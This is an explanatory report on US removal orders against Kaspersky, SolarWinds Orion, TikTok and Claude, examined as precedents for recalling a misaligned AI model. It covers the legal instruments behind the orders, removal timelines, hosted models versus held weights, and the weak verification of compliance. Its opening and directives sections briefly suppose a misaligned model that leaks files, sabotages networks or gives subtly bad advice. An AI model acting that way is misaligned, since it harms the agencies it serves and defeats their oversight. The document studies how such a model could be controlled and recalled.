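# Government-wide software removal orders as precedents for recalling an AI model

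## What is a government-wide removal order, and who must obey it?

An AI model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend. Tests before release can miss this. If someone finds the misalignment only after release, the model has to be recalled, which means ending all use of it on the developer's own computers, in other companies' products, and on any machine whose owner has a copy.

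A government-wide removal order is a binding instruction to government bodies to stop using a named product and take it off their systems. The US government has issued four prominent ones: against the antivirus software of the Russian company Kaspersky in 2017, against SolarWinds Orion (a network-monitoring program that Russian intelligence had tampered with) in 2020, against the video app TikTok in 2023, and against Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, in 2026. These orders were narrower than a recall because they bound only agencies and, to varying degrees, their contractors, while the general public could keep using the products.

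The government can issue a government-wide removal order through any of six legal instruments, which differ in who signs them, who must obey them, and what happens to an agency or company that doesn't.

### Homeland Security directives

Civilian agencies get their compulsory cybersecurity instructions from the Department of Homeland Security, usually as binding operational directives. *Title 44* of the U.S. Code defines such a directive as a compulsory direction to an agency for safeguarding federal information and systems against a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. The secretary of homeland security issues directives in consultation with the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, whose director can revise or repeal any that depart from the office's policies. Nobody has to warn the supplier before a directive is issued. The department's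 Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) handles the daily work.

A directive binds the civilian agencies of the executive branch, including for systems that contractors run on their behalf. It does not bind Congress, the courts, the states or private companies. It is not entirely clear which agencies are covered. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) that CISA tracked compliance at 99 civilian agencies although more than 99 existed. DHS issued eight directives between May 2015 and April 2019. Most concerned patching, email security or the protection of important systems, and only the Kaspersky directive ordered the removal of one vendor's products. CISA has since used another directive, 26-02, to order agencies to remove network-edge devices that their manufacturers no longer support,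 as HSToday reports in *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security*.

The emergency directive is the faster version. Under section 3553(h) of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, the secretary can order an agency to take "any lawful action" in operating a system when a threat, vulnerability or incident seriously endangers the agency's information security. But the secretary must give reasons, state how long the directive will last, choose the least intrusive means available and keep the period as short as practicable. The secretary has delegated this power to CISA's director, who used it against Orion. If a threat is imminent and a directive would be too slow, the secretary can use the department's own intrusion-prevention tools on agency networks, but cannot delegate that power.

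Both kinds of directive depend on a threat to information security, which the statute defines as protection from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. A misaligned model that leaked files or sabotaged a network would probably count as such a threat, but one that gave officials subtly bad advice might not.

The head of each agency has a legal duty to comply with a directive, but the sections that create the directives contain no fine or other penalty for ignoring one. The U.S. Code's *Title 40* instead lets the budget office enforce compliance by recommending a cut to the agency's technology budget, holding back funds that Congress has already approved, or appointing someone else to do the agency's technology buying. Those threats may work on an agency that delays for a year, but they are poorly suited to an emergency in which the damage happens over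 a weekend.

### Where the directives stop

Homeland Security directives do not reach national security systems. A system qualifies as one if its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities, code-making and code-breaking for national security, the command of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. It also qualifies if it is critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission, though systems for routine business such as payroll and logistics don't count as critical. Any system permanently protected as classified information requires also qualifies, whatever it does. The definition covers both an agency's own systems and those that contractors operate for it.

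Section 3553(d) of the U.S. Code excludes these systems from the department's authority. Under Section 3553(e), both kinds of directive must also exclude Defense Department and intelligence agency systems that process information, classified or not, whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on those agencies' missions. The budget office still has a general duty to oversee compliance and report to Congress, but the power to order the removal of a product from these systems belongs to other officials.

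So a directive against an AI model would bind the Department of Agriculture but have no force on a classified military network, even if both used the same model. This situation can already arise, because Claude became the first frontier model approved for classified networks under a July 2025 contract, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

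### Acts of Congress and rules for contractors

Congress can require a product's removal by statute, as it did with TikTok in December 2022. Removal depended on standards for agencies, which the act gave the budget office 60 days to write. The office used all 60. On 27 February 2023 its director issued *“No TikTok on Government Devices” Implementation Guidance* (Young, 2023), which gave agencies 30 days to take the app off their devices and block traffic to it, 90 days to end or amend contracts that might call for its use, and 120 days to write the ban into new solicitations.

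The memo binds every executive agency and has no blanket exemption for the military or the intelligence services. Agency heads may grant exceptions for national security, law enforcement or security research, one programme or operation at a time, and must reconsider each within a year. Each agency's chief information officer had to sign a notice of completion. The memo names no penalty for an agency that fails to comply, so it can be enforced only through the same budget powers as the directives.

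Companies that sell to the government are bound by their contracts, and the standard terms of those contracts come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The Defense Department, the General Services Administration (the government's central purchasing agency) and NASA write the FAR. A procurement rule in the FAR can forbid contractors to supply or use a product in government work. The FAR already contains separate restrictions on Kaspersky and TikTok. Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* describes a June 2026 proposal that would combine them with several others.

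Under the same proposal, a contractor would have 72 hours to report a breach of any supply-chain ban and would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it uses a banned product. *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that this inquiry covers information the company already has and does not require an audit. That is a light standard for a product that may come from several suppliers down the chain. A company that breaks the terms risks losing the contract, and serious failures can lead to debarment, a ban on new federal contracts that typically lasts up to three years.

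The supply-chain exclusion order was designed for untrustworthy suppliers and is the most elaborate of the six instruments. A 2018 law, now in Title 41 of the U.S. Code, set up a council of agencies to recommend two kinds of order. An exclusion order stops agencies from buying a product or dealing with a supplier, while a removal order in the statute's narrower sense takes the product off systems that already have it. The council must summarise the risk and explain why milder measures would not be enough, and the supplier then has 30 days to object. The secretary of homeland security, the secretary of defense or the director of national intelligence then decides, depending on whose systems are at stake, so a ban across the whole government needs three orders. Agencies "shall comply" with the orders, though the law allows for exceptions.

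The director of national intelligence issued the first public order of this kind in 2025, nearly seven years after the law passed. It named Acronis AG, a software company, and covered the intelligence agencies and systems holding their most tightly restricted information. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), the order took effect on 11 July, but contractors could not find it in the government's public contracting database until 18 September, almost ten weeks later.

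A contract clause, FAR's *52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), binds contractors to these orders, and they must include it in their subcontracts. They must check the database at least every three months. A company that finds it has supplied or used a banned product must report this within three business days and describe its efforts to prevent a repeat within another ten. But an order issued after the government invites bids applies to the resulting contract only if an official amends the solicitation or modifies the contract. Until then, the contractor must report the product but may keep using it.

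Section 3252 of Title 10 also lets the Pentagon, without a recommendation from the council, exclude a supplier from contracts involving national security systems. The secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to reduce supply-chain risk, which the statute ties to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and must notify Congress. A formal finding under this law or the 2018 one that a supplier endangers government systems is called a supply-chain risk designation.

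### Presidential instructions

The president can also tell agencies directly to stop using a product. Donald Trump did this with Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026, after a dispute over limits on its military use, and gave some agencies six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk the same day. The law firm Mayer Brown noted that, as of 2 March, the administration had not publicly identified the legal authority for either step.

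For agencies, that gap may make little practical difference in the first days. Agency heads work for the president and risk dismissal if they ignore an instruction. The president can issue the instruction without a notice period or a vote, and it can cover civilian, military and intelligence agencies together. But a president's statement does not change contractors' contracts, so what contractors must do depends on which of the other powers the government then uses.

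### Hosted models and model weights

Ordinary software is usually installed on the customer's machine, but an AI model may not be. The model is a large file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has a copy can run it on suitable hardware. Customers of a hosted model never receive that file. The model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send it text over a network and get text back.

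An agency removes a hosted model by closing accounts, withdrawing access keys and blocking the connection. There may be nothing to uninstall except the programs that call the model. The developer or cloud company can also end access from its side, which is a vendor shut-off. Held weights are harder to remove because each holder has to find and delete every copy, including backups and versions that someone has since retrained or renamed, and the developer can't disable copies on machines it can't reach. A removal order can compel an agency to delete its own copies, but it has no effect on copies that a foreign company or a private person has already downloaded.

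Many agencies will also use a model without knowing it, because a supplier has built it into another product. Earlier orders handled this unevenly. The Kaspersky directive, CISA's *BOD 17-01*, excluded Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products. Guidance under the Orion directive, CISA's *ED 21-01*, made each agency responsible for listing its systems in outside data centres and asking the providers whether they ran the affected versions. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives* describes how a central programme now gathers the answers from federally certified cloud services and passes them to agencies, though an agency still has to know which of its suppliers could be affected.

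### How to measure a removal

These orders can be compared with each other and with the recall of an AI model by how long it takes for use to stop, what share of copies is removed, and how good the proof of compliance is.

The most visible date in an order is often a deadline to begin, which makes it easy to misjudge how long removal takes. The Kaspersky directive gave agencies 30 days to look for the software, 60 to write a plan and 90 to start carrying it out. It set no deadline for finishing, but required a progress report every 30 days until the software was gone. Even when an order sets a deadline for finishing, agencies can miss it by a long time. A 2016 directive gave agencies 45 days to fix vulnerable network equipment. GAO found that they had dealt with about half of the affected devices after six months and did not report the job complete until October 2018, almost two years late.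 A directive is formally closed after the work ends, possibly months later.

In the first year of a directive on critical security flaws, agencies took a median of 16 days to close a flaw but an average of 53, because a few flaws stayed open for a very long time. In a recall of a misaligned model, the few slowest removals would be the main concern.

Calculating the share of copies removed requires knowing the total number of copies, which is usually the less reliable figure. If an agency reports removing every copy it found, its overseers still don't know how many it missed. This is why the Kaspersky directive called for agencies to report how they had searched as well as how many machines were affected. For hosted models, agencies would instead count the accounts, access keys and products that call the model.

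There are three ways to verify that an agency has complied, and the weakest is self-report, in which the agency's own officials state that they have finished. An automated scan is better if it can detect the product. An independent audit, by GAO or by an agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog), can check the agency's reports against its systems, but audits cover few agencies and tend to come late. Of the five directives GAO examined, CISA had checked two by scanning and relied on self-reports for the other three, including the Kaspersky directive. CISA officials explained that their scans could not reach inside agency networks and that they lacked the staff for manual checks.

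Whether an agency counts as having complied can depend on what proof is required. After the 2016 directive on network equipment, Homeland Security reported that all the agencies covered by the directive had completed the work. When GAO asked a random sample of 12 agencies for evidence, two could not show that they had.

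## How long did removing Kaspersky software take, and was it complete?

Civilian agencies took about seven months to report that they had removed Kaspersky's own products, though most of the agencies that had the software seem to have removed it within three months. Homeland Security accepted their reports without verifying them. Kaspersky code inside other companies' products was much harder to remove. In May 2018 officials said they could not meet the legal deadline for removing it, and no published figure shows whether or when they finished.

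### The years before the order

An antivirus program needs access to almost every file on a computer, so whoever controls it can use it as a powerful spying tool. The Daily Beast reported in *U.S. Government Can’t Get Controversial Kaspersky Lab Software Off Its Networks* that Kaspersky's program could search through files, upload them to the company's servers in Russia if its settings allowed, and follow instructions from headquarters. Jeanette Manfra, then Homeland Security's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, cited this access when she explained the removal order to Congress. Her written testimony, *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (Manfra, 2017), also cited some Kaspersky officials' ties to Russian intelligence and Russian laws that could force the company to help it.

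In May 2018 there was still no conclusive public evidence that Russia had used the software to spy, and Kaspersky has always denied helping Russia spy. In the best-known incident, the software copied classified documents from the home computer of a contractor for the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency. Kaspersky said it had collected the documents by accident, because they were in the same compressed file as a hacking tool, and had then deleted them. Manfra's argument didn't depend on this incident. She wrote that choosing an antivirus product is ultimately a matter of trust, and that the department didn't trust this one enough to allow it.

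Parts of the government had reached that conclusion years earlier. Manfra told a House hearing on 14 November 2017 that she had first learned of the concerns in about 2014. According to her testimony in the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity* (2018), officials then briefed agencies on the risk, largely in classified sessions. Agencies that focused on security or could receive classified briefings, including Homeland Security, removed the software. Many civilian agencies had no way to use classified information when deciding what to buy, and they kept the software. Manfra said she "was not satisfied with the progress" and looked for stronger measures.

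In July 2017 the General Services Administration took Kaspersky off its government-wide contracts, which stopped agencies from buying more copies through them but left existing copies in place. The removal order followed on 13 September, about three years after Manfra first heard of the problem. Agencies then reported the software gone in about a fifth of that time. Most of the delay came from the government's difficulty in turning a secret warning into a public order.

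### Ninety days to begin

The directive gave agencies 30 days to search their systems, and even those that found nothing had to report back. By day 60, an agency with the software had to submit a removal plan. The plan had to cover what the affected machines were used for, any contracts with Kaspersky, a timeline, the costs and the replacement product. It also had to name any security functions the agency would lose, because a computer without antivirus software is exposed until its owner installs something else. On day 90, which GAO dates to 13 December, agencies had to begin carrying out their plans.

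Several news reports wrongly described that start date as a deadline for finishing. On the day of the order, Fortune (2017) reported that agencies had to "completely discontinue" their use of Kaspersky within 90 days, and PYMNTS's *Feds Banned From Using Kaspersky Lab Products* gave the same deadline. Lamar Smith, who chaired the House science committee, told the November hearing that the directive sought complete removal after 90 days, although Manfra's written testimony for that hearing described day 90 as when removal should begin. An agency that still had Kaspersky on all the same machines on day 91 could have complied, as long as it had started work and sent in its reports.

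The wait was partly for legal reasons. The directive let Homeland Security change its instructions before day 90 if it received new information, and Manfra said the department's lawyers wanted Kaspersky to have a meaningful opportunity to respond. The company had until 3 November, received an extra week and sent a long reply on 10 November. Homeland Security issued its final decision on 6 December, a week before removal was due to start.

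Many agencies didn't wait for that decision. At the November hearing, Manfra said that some had gone straight to removing the software. By 13 December, Christopher Krebs, another senior Homeland Security official, had told reporters, "For the most part, we're closed out". Kaspersky Lab quoted his remark in its lawsuit, *Kaspersky DHS Appeal* (2017), to show that agencies had started removal before day 90. The complaint was reasonable, since a chance to object is much less useful after the customer has uninstalled the product.

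GAO found the same pattern in the 12 agencies it examined. Ten reported finding no Kaspersky products. One had removed the software before the 60-day deadline for planning, and the other finished removing it on 6 December. But GAO drew its sample from agencies that spent more than $30 million a year on cybersecurity, so these results are weak evidence about small agencies with few technical staff.

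The slowest agencies took until spring 2018. A Homeland Security spokesperson told Forbes that every agency had confirmed by 9 April, 208 days after the order, that it either had no Kaspersky software or had taken action to remove it (Brewster, 2019, *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban*). The department recorded the directive as completed on 27 July, 317 days after the order. The public figures don't show how many agencies were still working on removal between December and April.

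Even seven months was quick compared with the two years agencies needed to deal with the vulnerable network equipment covered by the 2016 directive. Removing Kaspersky was probably faster because few agencies had it and they could easily replace it. Several American companies sold antivirus software that did the same job, and agencies could install it without buying new machines.

### What the first searches found

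By the November hearing, 96 of 102 agencies had reported the results of their searches, and about 15% of those, or roughly 14 agencies, had found Kaspersky. Manfra said that in most cases the agency hadn't set out to buy it. The software had come bundled with something else, such as a new computer with antivirus already installed, which was one reason agencies needed time to find it.

The 15% figure is a share of agencies, so an agency with one affected laptop counts the same as one with thousands. Agencies also had to report how many machines were affected, but Manfra gave no total at the hearing and GAO's account of the directive doesn't include one, so nobody outside the government can work out what share of the copies had been removed by any given date.

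The six agencies that had missed the first deadline were very small. Some had only six to ten employees and lacked the tools to search their systems. Homeland Security helped them run the searches. Manfra refused to name the agencies, saying that this could help anyone who wanted to exploit the software and would damage the department's relationship with them. Nextgov's *Government Has Completed Phase Two of Kaspersky Ban* (2017) reports Manfra's statement that by 28 November all agencies had finished searching and had submitted plans where they needed them. The last searches therefore finished up to six weeks after the directive's deadline.

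When a congressman asked about penalties, Manfra replied that an agency in this position might need more resources rather than "a stick". Homeland Security had issued six binding directives by then and had taken no enforcement action under any of them. When an agency was slow, the department usually complained to someone more senior. GAO reported that it had done so with an agency's chief information officer or higher 22 times since its first directive in 2015.

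Removing the software also could not retrieve any information that it might already have sent to Russia. Manfra said the department was working with each affected agency to establish what had passed through the machines. It had found no conclusive evidence of a breach but was still reviewing the matter.

### How agencies looked for the software

The government had three ways to find Kaspersky products. Agencies searched their own systems and reported the results. Homeland Security's EINSTEIN system monitored traffic at the edges of agency networks and could reveal machines contacting Kaspersky's internet addresses. The department's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme gave agencies automated tools that recorded what was on their networks.

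Each method could miss copies. An agency's own search depended on the quality of its records and tools. Traffic monitoring could not detect a program that was switched off or never connected to Kaspersky. An inventory tool could examine only the equipment it covered, and it might list a firewall under the manufacturer's name without identifying Kaspersky code inside.

NASA is the best-documented example. On 13 October it told Homeland Security that it had found no Kaspersky-branded products, so it had nothing further to do under the directive. NASA had used a rival product, Symantec, as its standard antivirus software since 2010, and its procurement office had no record of buying Kaspersky.

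Yet NASA had found Kaspersky on a small number of machines between January 2013 and mid-August 2017, and staff removed it each time. Renee Wynn, NASA's chief information officer, told the hearing that the software had probably arrived with larger purchases. Staff had struggled to search thoroughly because the network had more than 160,000 components around the world, and the agency had only a fragmented view of them before it got automated tools. Wynn said these tools were "getting smarter", which let staff find copies they had previously missed.

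So NASA was among the 85% of agencies that reported finding no Kaspersky software, even though it had been on NASA's network during the previous few years. NASA's report may well have been accurate, because by October it had better tools and had already removed the software. But an agency with NASA's earlier tools could have checked its purchase records, found nothing and reported the same result while still having the software. The published figures don't distinguish between these two cases.

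What counted as removal was also in some doubt. Representative Clay Higgins cited Troy Newman, who ran a cybersecurity company, as saying that uninstalling a program can leave parts of it behind. Newman recommended uninstalling Kaspersky immediately and replacing the hard drive later. Wynn would not commit to either method and said that cybersecurity "is never a 100 percent deal". The directive required "full removal" but didn't specify whether an ordinary uninstall was enough.

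Homeland Security said in the directive, as published by CISA, that it would check agencies' compliance using both self-reports and "independent validation measures". Manfra told Congress that EINSTEIN and the inventory tools had improved the department's understanding of where the software was. But the department ultimately judged compliance from self-reports, so it presumably used its sensors to form a general picture without checking individual agencies' reports against them. GAO recommended that the department develop a way to check selected reports, concentrating on the greatest risks, and the department agreed.

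Homeland Security knew even less about the federal systems that contractors ran, because it depended on each agency to identify them. Manfra was confident that the largest agencies had checked their contractor-run systems, but she said she probably didn't have full insight into every contractor the civilian government used.

On 8 May 2018 Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who had led the campaign for a ban in Congress, announced that all federal agencies had complied. Manfra had earlier confirmed that agencies were in compliance but "stopped short of saying the removal was complete", according to Nextgov's *Kaspersky is Off All Federal Networks but Remains on Contractor Systems* (2018). However, Kirstjen Nielsen, the secretary of homeland security, told senators that contractors were still removing the software. She added that many suppliers "weren't even aware" that they had Kaspersky on their systems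 or in their products, The Washington Times (2018) reported.

### Code inside other companies' products

Software companies often build their products with components written by other companies. Kaspersky supplied development kits for this purpose, and its website listed scores of partners that had used them. According to The Daily Beast, these partners included the network-equipment makers D-Link, Check Point and Allied Telesis, which had put Kaspersky code into firewalls. Someone who bought such a product might never learn that Kaspersky had written its virus scanner.

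The directive did not cover this embedded code, and it also exempted two Kaspersky services, one for threat information and one for security training. At the November hearing, Manfra said the department had concentrated on products that were clearly identifiable as Kaspersky's and was still working on a process for the rest. Higgins objected that if the threat was serious enough to justify the order, the order should certainly cover the embedded code.

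Congress then closed the gap, at least on paper, with a ban that covered the Pentagon as well as civilian agencies. Section 1634 of the defence act for fiscal 2018 barred the government from using "any hardware, software, or services developed or provided, in whole or in part," by Kaspersky. President Trump signed it on 12 December 2017 (Fortune, *Donald Trump Signs Federal Ban on Kaspersky Lab Software*, 2017), and it took effect on 1 October 2018. The government amended its procurement rules in June 2018 to carry out the ban (National Security Archive, 2018).

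Agencies had a little over nine months to comply with an order much broader than the one they were already carrying out. In May 2018, officials told The Daily Beast that they couldn't meet the deadline. One said, "It’s messy, and it’s going to take way longer than a year."

The first difficulty was finding the code. Kaspersky would not say whether the list of partners on its website was complete, and by May it was sending American visitors to a version of the page without the list. Some officials were looking for Kaspersky code in places as unlikely as smartphone chips. Nielsen told senators that her department had used "assessments and modeling" to locate the code, which suggests the department lacked a full inventory. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required government contractors to disclose every component in their software, but it never passed.

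Even a complete list of products would not have given an accurate count. Juniper Networks, another equipment maker, said that its older products did not ship with Kaspersky and that customers had to choose to activate it. Of two agencies with the same model of firewall, one could therefore have been running Kaspersky while the other was not, and someone would have had to check how each firewall was set up.

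The second difficulty was money. An agency can replace an antivirus program fairly cheaply, but if the banned code is inside a router or firewall, the agency may have to buy a new device. Congress had ordered the removal without funding replacements, and one official said existing budgets had no room for them.

Most of The Daily Beast's sources were anonymous, and officials who want more money have a reason to describe a problem as unmanageable. But Nielsen's public testimony supports their main point, because suppliers that didn't know what was in their own products could hardly have told the government. When Shaheen asked for figures at the 8 May hearing, Nielsen offered to provide them later that day. Two weeks later, Shaheen's office still hadn't received them, and two congressional sources were unsure whether the department kept any data on embedded Kaspersky code.

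No completion figure for section 1634 appears to be public. A Homeland Security spokesperson told Forbes in 2019 that departments had also reported removing Kaspersky code embedded in third-party technology, but Brewster's article does not say how many products or devices that covered. GAO's audit covered the directive and mentioned section 1634's wider ban only briefly. The spokesperson's statement therefore cannot be checked against published evidence.

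### The company's lawsuits

Kaspersky sued over the directive on 18 December 2017 and later brought a second case against section 1634. It argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. A federal judge dismissed both cases on 30 May 2018 (Kollar-Kotelly, 2018, *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. et al v. Department of Homeland Security et al*).

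The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld that result on 30 November in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). The judges accepted that Congress was trying to protect government systems. They noted that Russia could use the products to get into those systems "with or without Kaspersky's willing cooperation", as quoted in ITPro's *Kaspersky loses Court of Appeals battle to reverse US government ban*.

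Kaspersky's lawsuits had little chance of affecting the removal. Agencies had mostly finished removing the branded products when the company filed its first complaint, and all of them had reported finishing before the first ruling. To keep its software in place, a company would have needed a court to suspend the order within weeks.

### Kaspersky traffic in 2019

The best outside evidence on whether the removal worked comes from the last two weeks of July 2019, almost two years after the directive and ten months after the wider ban took effect. Expanse, an American company that helps organisations find and monitor their internet-connected equipment, looked for traffic between its customers' networks and servers that Kaspersky controlled. Brewster reported that Expanse found such traffic on two US military networks, eight civilian government networks and the networks of 14 defence contractors.

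Unlike self-reporting, this method doesn't depend on an agency knowing what it owns. A firewall that contacts Kaspersky for updates produces traffic even if the agency's staff think of it as another company's product. Tim Junio, Expanse's co-founder, told Forbes that his team believed most of the problem came from embedded code of this kind.

But the traffic doesn't prove that agencies had kept banned products. In its press release, Expanse (2019) acknowledged that employees might have brought Kaspersky software onto the networks themselves. The published results don't name the networks or give the number of machines involved, so outsiders could not investigate individual cases. Expanse also sold tools for detecting unauthorised software, so it had a commercial interest in finding some.

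The count could also be too low. Expanse could not detect copies that did not contact Kaspersky during those two weeks, and its results covered only networks it monitored. Expanse said it had seen substantially more government and contractor organisations contact Kaspersky's servers at some point since October 2018.

Homeland Security responded by repeating that all agencies had confirmed compliance by April 2018. That statement and Expanse's findings could both be true. An agency that removed every Kaspersky-branded program but kept a firewall containing the company's code would have satisfied the directive while breaking the later law. An employee's personal laptop running Kaspersky software on an office network might have broken neither rule but would have produced similar traffic.

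Tracing each connection to a particular machine and identifying the software on it could have settled the question, but neither Expanse nor the government published such results. GAO published its audit six months later, but for this directive it relied on agencies' statements and documents rather than a new search of their networks.

TechRadar's *Government employees are still using Kaspersky despite the ban* reports that the security company Bitsight found 19 government agencies still using Kaspersky products in late 2024, nearly three months after a Commerce Department ban on selling them in the United States took effect. Some of these agencies may have been state or local bodies, which neither the directive nor section 1634 required to remove the software.

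## How quickly did agencies disconnect SolarWinds Orion, and what did that leave undone?

Civilian agencies disconnected Orion in days, whereas removing Kaspersky software had taken them about seven months. CISA told Congress that every civilian agency that reported running a tampered version had taken it offline within 72 hours of the order, though CISA relied on the agencies' own reports. Disconnecting Orion did not remove intruders who had already used it to get into a network, and some agencies were still working to evict them six months later.

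### How the attackers got in

Large organisations use Orion to monitor and manage their networks. It shows staff which machines are working and which are overloaded, and related SolarWinds tools help them install security patches and manage accounts with special privileges. To do this, Orion needs connections to much of the network and stores passwords for many of the machines on it. A retired official quoted in FedScoop's *SolarWinds' federal footprint is large, and compromise is a 'nightmare scenario'* said agencies put such tools in "the most sensitive parts of their network".

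Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). It then hid malicious code in Orion updates that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. When customers installed these updates, the code opened a back door into their networks. Agencies that kept Orion up to date were therefore more exposed than those that didn't.

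SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 of its 33,000 active Orion customers had installed a tampered version. The Russians used the back door against far fewer of them. By March 2021 CISA had confirmed that the wider spying campaign had compromised nine federal agencies, mainly, it seems, to read unclassified email. But in December 2020 nobody knew which customers the Russians had chosen, so the order had to cover all of them.

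### The order of 13 December 2020

CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-01 late on a Sunday night and gave agencies until noon on Monday to report that they had disconnected Orion. The directive described disconnection as the only known way to limit the danger. CISA (2020) noted that the order was only its fifth emergency directive.

Agencies with trained staff had to copy the memory or operating systems of their Orion servers before disconnecting them. Turning a server off erases its working memory, which might have shown what an intruder had done. Agencies without trained staff disconnected their servers right away. CISA later explained that agencies able to collect evidence should take a server off the network but leave it running, while the others should turn it off. Agencies without trained staff therefore probably lost more evidence than the others.

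Every affected agency then had to immediately disconnect or power down a broad range of Orion versions. It also had to block outside traffic to any machine where Orion had been installed and remove any accounts the attackers controlled. Each department's chief information officer had to attest to CISA that the affected machines were off or disconnected.

SolarWinds, meanwhile, urged its customers to install its latest update, according to Defense One's *Feds Race to Turn Off SolarWinds Products Amid Biggest Hack in Years* (2020). But CISA included that update in the range of versions to disconnect, and told agencies not to reinstall Orion, even with a new patch, until CISA gave permission.

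Five days later CISA narrowed the list to the versions that contained the back door, and SolarWinds' recommended update was not among them. Some agencies may therefore have switched off clean copies. Acting overnight was still reasonable, since CISA could not have known that Sunday which versions were safe and had no reason to rely on a supplier that had failed to notice the tampering for months.

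### How many agencies complied

No official count of the agencies that ran Orion is public. The Pulse of GovCon, a market research firm, searched contract records and found at least 32 federal bodies that had bought it since 2006. FedScoop pointed out that some might have stopped using it. Other buyers were probably missing, because the records were incomplete and 48 resellers had handled some of the 204 known contracts. The list also counted five parts of the Interior Department and five parts of the Defense Department as separate bodies. The directive didn't bind the Defense Department.

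No public data show how many agencies met the Monday deadline, either. The earliest figure is for 72 hours after the order, which was Wednesday night, more than two days after the deadline. CISA officials gave Congress two versions of it. On 10 March 2021, Wales and Goldstein (2021) wrote in *Modernizing the Federal Civilian Approach to Cybersecurity* that 100% of the devices running affected versions had gone offline by that Wednesday night. Eight days later, in testimony for a Senate hearing, the agency's acting director, Brandon Wales, made the narrower claim that 100% of the agencies "that reported using" an affected version had taken it offline (Wales 2021, *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*).

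The difference matters because an agency that didn't know it had Orion would not have reported using it. Its copy would make the first statement false but not the second. CISA's evidence could support only the second, narrower statement.

That evidence came from a form on which, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pull the Plug* (2020), agencies had to state whether they had disconnected all affected copies and list the versions and number of copies involved. CISA should therefore have a total, but neither statement to Congress included one. Wales told senators at the March hearing that CISA had to ask agencies to find out how many SolarWinds devices they had. "CISA does not have access into those," he said, as quoted in KTVZ's *Traditional cyber protections 'unable to stop' adversaries, cyber agency chief says*. The government's sensors still mostly monitored the edges of its networks.

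Copies run by outside companies were probably the hardest to count, because agencies had to ask each hosting company about them. In January, CISA was still giving instructions on how to do so. If a commercial host found an affected version, the agency had to report it as a security incident and describe any data exposed. The 72-hour figure may not include some of these copies.

Even so, the agencies' reports on Orion deserve more trust than their reports on Kaspersky. Network staff had chosen Orion and used it every day, and the same staff probably carried out the order, whereas Kaspersky had often got onto networks unnoticed. The directive also gave them the name and digital fingerprint of a tampered file to search for.

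These differences also help explain the speed. Agencies could turn off a limited number of servers without first buying a replacement, and CISA did not have to give SolarWinds weeks to object. Everyone could also see that the threat was real, because Russia had already used Orion to break into government departments, whereas the case against Kaspersky rested mainly on what Russia might do.

### What the auditors checked

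The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, is one of the few agencies known to have had an outside check on its response to the directive. Its inspector general began a review on 15 January 2021, about a month after the order. For December and January, the review covered the SEC's compliance with the directive and its supplements and its first response to the intrusion.

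The inspector general sent the results to the SEC's management on 3 August 2021 but did not publish them. SEC OIG's *Final Management Letter* (2021), a public notice of two short paragraphs, says that the full letter contains sensitive information about the SEC's technology. The public therefore can't tell whether the SEC met the noon deadline, how many copies of Orion it had, or whether its report to CISA was accurate. There are good reasons to keep such details from attackers, but stating publicly whether the SEC had complied probably would not have helped anyone break in.

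The review took 200 days, and its results arrived almost eight months after the directive. That was far too late to help find servers that people had forgotten to disconnect.

Other reviews looked at different questions. Homeland Security's inspector general found that CISA had too few staff, no secure communications system and too little secure office space during the response, Defense Daily reported. Some CISA staff also had limited access to intelligence. GAO reviewed the response across the government by reading official documents and agencies' incident reports and interviewing officials. GAO learned much about the problems agencies had noticed this way, but it did not independently test whether every copy of Orion had gone offline.

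### The terms for reconnecting

The directive suspended the use of Orion but did not ban it permanently. CISA said from the start that it would later tell agencies how to rebuild their servers and reinstall the software. On 30 December it ordered agencies still running unaffected versions to install a newer release by the end of the next day. The National Security Agency had examined that release and confirmed that the malicious code was gone, according to CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020).

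Full terms for reconnecting followed on 6 January 2021, 24 days after the original order. They depended on what had happened on each network:

- If a network had never run a tampered version, the agency could keep using Orion once it had updated and secured it.
- If a network had run a tampered version but the back door had done no more than send its first signals to the attackers, the agency could rebuild Orion. It first had to investigate thoroughly and update CISA on what it had found.
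- If the attackers had gone further into a network, the agency had to keep the affected servers disconnected and consult CISA before rebuilding anything.

An agency that wanted to use Orion also had to formally accept the remaining risk. It had to cut Orion's servers off from the public internet, keep their logs for at least 180 days, and install future updates within 48 hours of release. An agency rebuilding a tampered copy had to change every password the old server had used.

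CISA warned that even the checked release carried some risk. The attackers had spent a long time inside the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and presumably knew the code well, so they might find other weaknesses in it. CISA told agencies to weigh this risk against Orion's usefulness for monitoring their networks.

Agencies lost that help when they switched Orion off, just as the same directive told them to look for intruders. The attackers might have controlled Orion, which made it unreliable for finding them, so switching it off may have hurt security less than routine maintenance. There seems to be no public estimate of either effect. Any agency that dropped Orion for good also had to replace it. The retired official who spoke to FedScoop expected the whole clean-up to take months and perhaps cost millions of dollars.

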